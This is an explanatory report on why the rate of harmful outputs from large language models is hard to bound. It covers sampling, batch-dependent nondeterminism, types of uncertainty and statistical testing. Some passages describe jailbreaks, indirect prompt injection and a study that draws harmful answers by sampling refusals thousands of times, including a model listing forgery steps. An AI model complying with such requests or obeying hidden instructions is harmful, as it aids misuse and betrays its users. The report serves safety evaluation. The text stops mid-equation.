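# Why the Risk of a Large Language Model Is Hard to Bound: Random Outputs, Undisclosed Training Data and Unmeasured Ignorance

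## What it means to bound the risk of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and companies build chat assistants, coding tools and automated agents on it. Some of its outputs do harm, such as a wrong drug dose, an invented legal precedent or a command that deletes the wrong records. In older branches of engineering, the maker of a safety-critical part must show that the part will fail no more often than a stated limit. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, mention limits of one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, or lower. A similar limit for a language model is hard to defend, partly because of how the model produces text.

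### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which controls how far the output departs from the most probable next token. If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at temperature 1, and 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely and reduces the lowest-scoring token's probability from about one in 11 to one in 63, but not to zero.

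The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. It could instead always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero. According to Russinovich, Salem and colleagues (2024) in ACM Queue, applications seldom do this and instead sample to produce varied text. Many also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the three-token example at temperature 1, k = 2 and p = 0.9 both discard the least probable token and leave the other two with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269.

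The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. An unlucky early token can therefore determine the rest of the answer. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether the sky is blue. If its first token happens to be "No", it may go on to invent an explanation. Small chances of error also add up over a long answer. If every token had an independent 0.1 percent chance of introducing an error, a 500-token answer would contain at least one error 39 percent of the time. Real tokens depend on one another, so this figure only illustrates the scale.

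The scores come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. It can't memorise that much, so it retains an approximate summary, including false statements. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning, developers rate its outputs, often by asking people which of several answers they prefer, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more probable. In this report, "training corpus" means the data for all these stages. The later stages teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by shifting probabilities, so even a very probable refusal is not certain.

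### The quantity to bound

Let q(x) be the probability that the model's output to prompt x is harmful, over repeated sampling. If a service receives N prompts, then

expected harmful outputs = N × the average of q(x) over the prompts received.

The equation holds whether or not the failures are independent of one another. Suppose a service handles 10 million prompts a day. For nearly all of them q(x) is one in ten million, and for 1,000 of them it is 0.05. The ordinary prompts then contribute about one harmful output a day and the 1,000 awkward ones contribute 50. One hundredth of one percent of the traffic causes 98 percent of the harm. (Risk in the usual sense also weighs each harm by its severity, which would put a weight on every term of the sum. The difficulties below are the same with or without the weights.)

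A bound is an upper limit on such a probability, with a confidence level and a named population of prompts. "With 95 percent confidence, the average of q(x) over the questions that this bank's customers send is at most one in 100,000" is a bound. "The model is 99.999 percent safe" is not, because it doesn't specify the population of prompts. The population matters when interpreting test results. For example, McDermid and colleagues observe that in evaluations of leading models, jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round the safety training) succeed in tens of percent of attempts. That rate is far higher than one in a million, but it applies to hostile prompts. How much it implies for a tool that plans shipping routes depends on who can type into the tool.

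q(x) is a probability because the model's output is random. One trial reveals very little about it, since a prompt with q(x) = 0.01 passes a single test 99 times out of 100. Russinovich and colleagues point out that a model that recalls a fact with 99 percent reliability might fail one time in a hundred on every wording of the question, or it might always succeed on 99 percent of the plausible wordings and always fail on the rest. If the failure is harmful, the average of q(x) is 0.01 either way. Repeating one prompt a thousand times will expose the model that fails at random, but will most likely miss the model that fails on particular wordings. Even failures that repetition can expose make testing harder. FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, an entry in a risk catalogue for the financial industry, describes faults that come and go between runs, so that engineers cannot tell whether a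 score changed because the system changed or by chance.

The training corpus affects which prompts have a high q(x). *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model trained mostly on English may do badly in a language with little written text. A model whose training ended before 2023 may place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami, an example given in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026). If the corpus contains a style of writing associated with a particular error, such as that of conspiracy theories, Russinovich and colleagues expect prompts in that style to produce the error. Someone with access to the corpus would know to test for these weaknesses. Outsiders usually have no such access, so they have much less to guide them in finding the 1,000 awkward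 prompts among 10 million.

The model's ignorance raises q(x) and also makes harmful outputs harder to count, because the errors look like correct answers. Training rewards plausible continuations. Yang and colleagues point out that these need not be true, and report that the standard training objective leads to overconfidence. Russinovich and colleagues include in their article, and label as such, a reference that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up, with a link that leads to a paper on astrophysics. Without the label, a reader who did not follow the link would have had no reason to doubt the reference. If reviewers recognise only a share s of the harmful outputs, the rate they measure is s times the true one. With s = 0.5, a measured rate of two per million means a true rate of four per million, but the reviewers cannot learn s from the same data.

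### Two kinds of uncertainty, and whose they are

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which remains no matter how much anyone learns, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent (aleatoric), or can have a best estimate of 20 percent that is uncertain because there is too little data (epistemic).

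Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the analysis. A coin toss is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty, yet *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that somebody who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. Researchers also disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses, that the answer is always yes or that it is always no. One school of thought calls the learner's epistemic uncertainty maximal because the hypotheses disagree completely, while another calls it close to zero because only two hypotheses are left. Conversation blurs the distinction further, because a vague question has no single right answer at first but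 may have one after the model asks what the user meant.

It is tempting to equate a model's random output with aleatoric uncertainty. That would be a mistake. Suppose a model names Kigali as the capital of Rwanda in 70 runs out of 100 and some other city in the remaining 30. The question has one answer, so the variation comes from what the model does not know. A hundred different replies to a request for a joke are no sign of ignorance at all. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly classes variation between runs as a mixture of both kinds. Greedy decoding would make the answer about Rwanda the same every time, or nearly so, without adding any geography. (Formulas that try to split the mixture need a section of their own.)

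So far we have discussed gaps in the model's knowledge of the world, but an evaluator can also lack knowledge of the model. If she knew that q(x) was exactly 0.01, she would still not know whether the next run will go wrong, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. If she cannot tell whether q(x) is 0.01 or 0.0001, her uncertainty is epistemic, and more runs will shrink it. A model may have learned no Kinyarwanda, and an evaluator who has established this can warn users not to rely on it for that language. A model may also be excellent when nobody has the evidence to show it. Gaps in the model's knowledge increase the risk, but the evaluator cannot put a limit on that risk because she doesn't know enough about the model.

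*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to a lack of knowledge, because there is little historical data, developers know more than outsiders, and behaviour in the laboratory gives no certainty about behaviour elsewhere. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how engineers assess an existing system that they cannot test exhaustively. They have direct evidence for the range they tested, and beyond it they rely on the record of similar systems and on mature theories of how to extrapolate. This method is hard to apply to language models because the training data that would show which prompts resemble the tested ones is mostly undisclosed.

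An honest evaluator therefore gives a range. In an example from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), she would put the chance of inaccurate output between 25 and 50 percent instead of at 40 percent. A bound on the risk depends on the upper end of that range. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further and asks researchers to quantify the risk that plausible failures remain undetected, because a test that found no failures may not have covered the cases where they occur.

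### Whether risk can belong to a model

All of this assumes that a model brings some risk of its own, here called model-level risk, to whatever people build with it. Risk catalogues and industry guides make the same assumption in different words. The FINOS entry says that language models "inherently involve stochastic processes", which refers to sampling and so depends partly on settings. Russinovich and colleagues make a stronger claim with the word "intrinsic". They list three intrinsic behaviours: hallucination (confident false content), jailbreaks, and indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in a document or email that it was only supposed to read. They see no simple fix for any of them, and think that hallucination and jailbreaks are probably inherent to language models.

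van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom (2026), in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, draw the line by who is in control. After 62 interviews with executives from 41 organisations, they separate embedded risks, which a customer inherits with the technology, from enacted risks, which come from the customer's own choices about prompts, permissions and review. Their embedded risks include the drift that follows when a vendor updates the model. This matters for bounds, since a limit that holds for one version may not hold for the next. The interviews record what executives have run into and worry about; they do not measure how often models fail.

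Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject most of this way of talking. They argue that almost no safety question can be answered without specifying the context. Their best example is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click a link, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse legitimate ones too. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

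Later work makes the objection more precise and adds some data. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) distinguishes harmful content, which can be judged from the output alone, from harmful actions, which also depend on context. For example, a command to delete user 7731 is harmless as text, but whether carrying it out does harm depends on what the user authorised and on whether the instruction came from the user or from a planted document. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving AI and children and found that the harm was overwhelmingly "sociotechnical", meaning that it arose more from deployment settings, institutions and misuse than from the model alone. This is strong evidence about harms that people notice and report, but weaker evidence about errors with no outward sign, because those seldom reach an incident database.

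Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to other failures such as bias and accidents. They make exceptions for content that is bad whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also grant that studying the model makes sense when people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice. Cullen (2024) makes a similar point in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the system, and that a blanket rule in either direction doesn't help.

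The definition of q(x) shows how much of the dispute is left. Write it out as

q(x) = Σ p(y | x) · h(y, c), summed over all possible outputs y,

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and h(y, c) is 1 if that output does harm in circumstances c and 0 if it does not. The model supplies p. The deployment supplies h, and it also supplies N and the mix of prompts. With phishing, p is the same for the marketer and the criminal and only h differs, so no change to the model can separate them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that, and right that a single risk figure for a model, with no context attached, means very little. A tendency to state false doses is different. It sits in p, and it enters the sum for a hospital, a pharmacy and a worried parent alike, though h will vary between them.

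Safety engineers call a single fault that brings down several systems at once a common cause failure. McDermid and colleagues expect language models to be prone to it, since even two different models will probably share limitations if they learned from the same data. Shared limitations make failures cluster without changing their expected number. Suppose 100 applications each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one fails per day, and they will almost certainly never all fail on the same day. If they all fail from the same fault in the same model, the average is still one per day, but all 100 fail together on about one day in a hundred.

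## Why the same prompt gives different outputs

The formula for q(x) simplifies by treating p(y | x), the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, as if the model alone determined it. The computers that run the model, the other customers using them at the same time and the software that assembles the prompt also affect p, some of them even when the operator has switched sampling off. An evaluator who measures q(x) on one installation therefore can't assume it is the same on another.

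*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation into layers. The paper is about agents, which are programs that let a model call tools such as a search engine or a refund system and act on the results, but the upper layers apply to any chatbot.

| Layer | What varies | What would make a run repeatable |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draw of each token | Greedy decoding or a fixed seed |
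| Model computation and serving | The token probabilities, through rounding, batching, routing and model version | Special arithmetic routines and a frozen version, seldom in the customer's hands |
| Context construction | The text that reaches the model, including retrieved documents, memory and the list of tools | Saving the exact context and using it again |
| Parsing and orchestration | How the program reads the output, and when it retries or gives up | Fixed program version, rules and timing |
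| Tools and environment | Web pages, databases, the clock, other people | Recorded or simulated responses |

Hydari and Iqbal add a final layer for the business outcome, which depends on all the others.

### Deliberate sampling

Sampling is the best-known source of variation and the easiest to control. The program picks tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the program divides the range from 0 to 1 into consecutive intervals of those lengths and picks the token whose interval contains the next number. The third token's interval runs from 0.30 to 0.60, so 0.45 selects that token.

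The same seed always produces the same random numbers, so if the token probabilities are also the same, the text will be too. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, and Hydari and Iqbal supply code that readers can use to check this on two separately loaded copies of the small model GPT-2. In a commercial service, however, the token probabilities vary slightly between requests.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

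Greedy decoding often gives different text for the same prompt, even though it uses no random numbers. Rounding is part of the reason.

A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because 1253.4 does not fit. What gets lost depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by an AI company, gives an extreme case, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

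(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Suppose a program adds 0.1, a huge number and the negative of that huge number. The total is 0.1 if the huge numbers cancel first, but 0 if the program first adds 0.1 to the huge number, because rounding removes the 0.1. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two to three decimal digits, and they compute every token's score from sums with thousands of terms. Adding those terms in a different order can give a slightly different score.

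The order of additions can change between two identical requests, and Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation for this is incomplete. The explanation is that the thousands of cores in a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times and the program adds up their results as they arrive. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. According to the lab, however, a model generating text hardly ever adds numbers in order of arrival, and a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices repeatedly gets exactly the same result each time. A control experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) supports the lab. The researchers ran each test sequence by itself twice, and the preferred token never changed.

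The lab attributes most of the variation to batching. A server processes many requests together, in a batch, because GPUs are most efficient that way. When the batch is large, each core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial sums. Suppose the sum is 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, rounded to three significant digits after every step. One core adding from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Two cores that add two terms each get 100 and 0.8, which add up to 101 after rounding.

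A system has batch invariance if a request's result does not depend on which other requests share its batch. Most servers lack this property but would produce the same output given exactly the same batch, so their operators can truthfully call them deterministic. A customer still sees the output vary, because the batch depends on how busy the server is, which she cannot control.

Most of these disturbances have no visible effect, because greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token and that token usually stays the same. They can change the output when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a reasoning task. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding picked a different word. After that, the model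 was continuing a different text, and nothing makes the two versions converge again.

Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, at 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the routines for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers, with batch-invariant versions that always add in the same order. When it repeated the test with these versions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

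### How much the variation matters

Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. To find out whether right answers also turn into wrong ones, Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations (two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes). Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

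The accuracy figure amounts to only about three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Yet more than 90 percent of its MATH500 answers differed somewhere between configurations, so most of the changed answers must have stayed right or stayed wrong. This helps a little in bounding the average of q(x), which is much steadier than the individual answers. But testing an important prompt once is not enough to establish how the model will answer it.

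More precise arithmetic removes nearly all the variation. In 32-bit format, which keeps about seven decimal digits, accuracy on the 30 problems did not change and only 2.2 percent of MATH500 answers diverged. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found the same pattern in a much smaller model. Over 32,640 steps, putting a sequence in a batch of 32 changed the top token 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in a more precise 16-bit format and never in 32-bit format.

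Services that sample are also affected, because the token probabilities themselves vary between runs. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, over 50 runs per configuration on four kinds of accelerator, with randomly chosen questions filling the rest of each batch. For roughly 90 percent of these tokens the probability varied by less than 0.01 percent, and for about 1 percent it varied by as much as 5 percent. The share of tiny variations is large partly because most of the ten tokens have probabilities close to zero anyway. Among tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the variation was considerable, and it was similar for every model and accelerator.

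The softmax accounts for this. When two tokens compete, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes the leading token's probability p by about

p × (1 − p) × d.

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.525, while one of 0.99 rises only to 0.991. A probability of one in a million becomes 1.1 in a million. Rounding can therefore decide whether a model refuses or complies when the two are almost equally likely. It will not turn a one-in-a-million token into a common one, so other sources of error matter more to an evaluator who wants the order of magnitude of a rare failure.

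It does complicate her measurements, however, and the literature offers no simple correction. Fu and colleagues found that variation grows with batch size, Yuan and colleagues found that it tends to be greater in small batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size hardly matters. They used different models and measured different quantities, so all three may be right about their own set-ups. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that, in batches of eight, batching changed one model's scores at more than half of the steps when sequences were 384 tokens long but at none when they were 512 tokens long, so a tester who used only the longer sequences would have missed the problem.

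The same two researchers asked whether training could make near-ties rarer. To the usual training objective they added a penalty,

max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two highest scores and m is the lead that the top token should have. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured disturbance, on the reasoning that the leader's score might fall by that percentile while the runner-up's rose by the same amount. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty cut token flips on 256 school mathematics questions from 197 to 128, a reduction of 35 percent. The share of answers that changed when the question ran in a batch fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent.

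Training with the penalty lowered accuracy on the full test set from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. The remaining flips occurred at score gaps as wide as before, so the training made flips less frequent without ruling any out, and the benefit disappeared on other kinds of text. The trained models had at most about half a billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. Before the penalty, there were 197 flips in about 30,000 steps, or about one in 150, and these were enough to change more than half of the answers, which averaged 119 tokens.

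### Routing and silent updates

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the router doesn't choose at random and can make the same choice every time for the same input, weights, batch and software. But a different batch can change where a token goes. If an implementation spreads the work by limiting how many tokens each expert processes per batch, other customers' tokens can fill an expert's capacity and send a token to a different one. The result then comes from different parameters, which is a larger change than a different rounding of the same sum. Hydari and Iqbal give no figure for how often this happens.

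Providers also change the model itself. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a cloud provider may replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it. They cite OpenAI's 2024 documentation, in which the company warned that identical requests could give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI let customers set a seed and gave them a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice when the underlying system has changed, but it promised only "mostly consistent" results.

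Rounding changes each score by a small, measurable amount, but a new model version can change q(x) by any amount on any prompt. An unannounced update can therefore invalidate a bound without the customer knowing.

### How one token becomes a different action

A flipped token usually changes the phrasing of a chat reply, but in an agent it can change the action taken. Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent's work as a loop in which the model writes some text, the program reads the text as an action, a tool carries out the action and returns a result, and the program adds the result to the context for the next round. Any difference in one round becomes part of the input to the next.

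Their running example is a customer who wants a refund. Suppose that when the model names a tool, it gives "look up the order" a probability of 0.637, "escalate the case" 0.202, "ask for clarification" 0.142 and "deny the request" 0.019. If 1,000 customers sent the same message, a model that samples would look up the order for about 637 of them and deny the request for about 19. With greedy decoding, it would look up the order every time. In another of their examples, an agent writes a database query that selects records whose status is "active", but in a second run it also includes those marked "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens, but if the agent then deletes whatever the query returned, the second run deletes the pending records too.

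Small differences of this kind soon make two runs diverge. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, and at each one has a 95 percent chance of choosing its usual option and a 5 percent chance of choosing one particular alternative. Two runs agree on a given decision with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and on all ten with probability 0.37. Many of the runs that diverge would still end well. Hydari and Iqbal's examples are constructed and do not measure how often real agents diverge.

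Even if a model always generated the same text from the same input, an agent built on it could still act differently from one run to the next. Between runs, an order may ship, a web page may change, or a database may take too long to reply, so the program tries something else. To repeat a run, an engineer must freeze all of this or replay a recording of it. For this reason, Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the full context, every tool call and every result. The final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

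### What determinism costs and what it buys

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they give up some of the optimizations that servers normally use. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each on Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model than the one in its Feynman test. The standard software took 26 seconds, and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A version with a better attention routine took 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, an open-source program for running models, though on a different workload. At release, SGLang's deterministic mode did not support mixtures of experts, and the developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

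The other option, 32-bit arithmetic, doubles both memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. As a compromise, they propose storing the model in 16-bit format and converting each piece to 32 bits just before use. This method needs 34 percent less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

The main benefit of reproducible outputs is that an operator can replay them. If an assistant has told a patient to take a dangerous dose, a developer who can reproduce the answer can look for its cause and check that a repair works on that prompt. If a test score changes, the developer knows that the system has changed, whereas the engineers in the FINOS entry could not rule out chance. Thinking Machines Lab also reports a benefit for reinforcement learning, where small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software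 that learns from them can disrupt training. In its experiment, training collapsed partway through when the mismatch was left uncorrected, but ran smoothly when the two agreed bit for bit.

Repeatable outputs also help auditors. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an audit has to check that the declared inputs produce the declared outputs. Hatta is writing mainly about rebuilding a model from its ingredients, but the same reasoning applies to the model's answers. If an auditor reruns a request and gets a different text, she can't tell from that text whether the provider has swapped the model or the server was just busy.

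Joshi and colleagues agree that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression testing, but they object to determinism as the normal way to run and judge a model. They distinguish three goals that people tend to conflate when they use the word "reproducible". Bitwise determinism means identical text every time. Distributional reproducibility means that different answers recur with the same frequencies. Semantic stability means that the substance of the answer survives resampling and small changes to the prompt. A bound on q(x) needs stable frequencies, and identical text is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

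They evaluated 17 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, on four older tests of language understanding. They reworded the test questions in three ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged, then divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals. A model that scores 90 percent on the originals and 72 percent on the rewordings has a ratio of 0.80. With greedy decoding, the model they list as Claude had ratios between 0.79 and 0.82, so rewording the questions reduced its accuracy by about a fifth. When they sampled ten answers and took the majority, the ratios rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

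Joshi and colleagues conclude that deterministic inference hides what a model can do. Their comparison doesn't quite support this, because it gives sampling ten attempts and a majority vote but gives greedy decoding only one attempt. The vote may account for the whole gain, and users of an ordinary chatbot see only one answer. Sampling also doesn't require unrepeatable arithmetic. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, so a tester could draw the same ten samples again. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a server whose results depend on other customers' requests. It does give good reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer per question, and it shows that a model can be perfectly repeatable on one wording of a question and wrong on another.

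The case against relying on greedy answers is stronger for harm. Suppose the model's reply to a dangerous request can start with one of three tokens. "Sure" has probability 0.40 and begins a harmful answer, while "I" and "Sorry" have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 and begin refusals. Under sampling, the probability of a harmful answer, q(x), is 0.40. Greedy decoding always picks "Sure", so q(x) becomes 1, although the model was more likely to refuse. If "Sure" had 0.30 and "I" had 0.45, greedy decoding would always refuse, and q(x) would fall from 0.30 to 0. Fully deterministic greedy decoding makes every q(x) either 0 or 1, and the average over all prompts can be higher or lower than under sampling.

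An evaluator who sees a single refusal under greedy decoding can't tell whether a service that samples would comply 30 percent of the time or once in a billion. Joshi and colleagues criticize safety tests based on greedy runs for the same reason, and add that determinism makes a known attack work every time. If the service itself is greedy and batch-invariant, one run does show how that version of the model will respond to that exact prompt, but the evaluator has to test again when a customer words the question differently.

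## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

An evaluator who has seen one refusal can run the model again. Each further run without a harmful output lowers the highest plausible failure rate, and a short formula gives that rate.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose she runs n independent trials and sees no harmful output. If each trial had a probability q of harm, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

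(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0003, which still allows 300 harmful outputs in a million prompts. A bound of one in a million, the weakest of the limits that McDermid and colleagues mention, takes about 3 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes 4.7 million trials.

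A model that meets this limit can still do harm at scale. If q is exactly one in a million, a million prompts will produce one harmful output on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce about a thousand harmful outputs daily.

The meaning of the bound depends on what counts as a trial. If the evaluator draws each prompt at random from a service's traffic and runs it once, she bounds the average of q(x) over that traffic. If she repeats one prompt n times, she bounds q(x) for that prompt only. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10 million daily prompts had a q(x) of 0.05, and the average over all of them was about five in a million. A random test of 10,000 prompts would include one of those 1,000 on average, and would produce no harmful output 95 percent of the time. The resulting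 bound of 300 in a million would be correct but about 60 times the true average, and the test would not show which prompts cause the failures.

Weaker claims take much less testing to support. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the methods of conventional software reliability to language models. Its example is an assistant that answers billing questions, which a company will accept only if the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5 percent per conversation. By the rule of three, about 120 conversations without a serious failure would be enough.

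The outcomes would have to be independent, though, and Zhao warns that they often aren't. Turns in a conversation affect one another, and separate requests may share a retrieved document or a cached result. Suppose a test consists of 100 conversations with 20 responses each, and failures within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction for clustered data divides the 2,000 responses by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 300 independent responses. If none of the responses fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1 percent instead of 0.15 percent. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) start every run in a new session with no shared context, but acknowledge that nobody can verify independence through a closed provider's interface. If the provider stored the first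 answer and returned it every time, a thousand runs would give no more information than a single run.

### The same request 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more harmful output appears when models answer the same request many times instead of once. The researchers used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, as written, without any jailbreak. One asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Five open models with safety training answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with sampling at temperature 1. Another language model, fine-tuned as a judge by the benchmark's makers, scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

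| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the number of requests rose from one to 56. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Even at conservative sampling settings, the same prompt sometimes produced a failure and sometimes did not, and models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks differed substantially when sampled repeatedly.

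The last column includes every request for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful, so it does not give the chance that a user receives a harmful answer. If q(x) is 0.0001, the request has a 63 percent chance of being included, but someone who asks once will almost always get a refusal.

The column also doesn't rank the models by average risk. Suppose model A has a q(x) of 0.01 on a tenth of the requests and zero on the rest, while model B has a q(x) of 0.0002 on 70 percent of them and zero on the rest. After 10,000 samples per request, B would have given a harmful answer to about 60 percent of requests and A to only 10 percent, although A's average risk is seven times higher. Angell and colleagues found that the order of two real models changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B was at first harmful on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but on more after 1,000 samples per request.

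### When the judge is wrong

The experiment produced more than 15 million answers, too many for people to read, so its results depend on the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one flag on each request, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may make errors, but they report no false-positive rate.

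The results put an upper limit on the false-positive rate, provided it was the same for every model and request. Olmo was flagged on 17.9 percent of requests. Even if all of those flags were false, the false-positive rate would be about two in 100,000, which is too low to explain most of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

The judge's error rate may well differ between models, however. A judge could classify every curt refusal correctly and still misclassify answers that mix a warning with some information. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B answers a request about forging identity documents by noting that this is illegal and then listing general steps "for educational purposes". The judge gave this answer 0.75, just enough to count as harmful. How much such an answer would help a forger is debatable. The increase in the table is probably mostly real, but nobody can tell from the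 published figures how much of it comes from the judge's errors.

A simple equation relates the measured rate to the true one:

measured rate = s × q + f × (1 − q),

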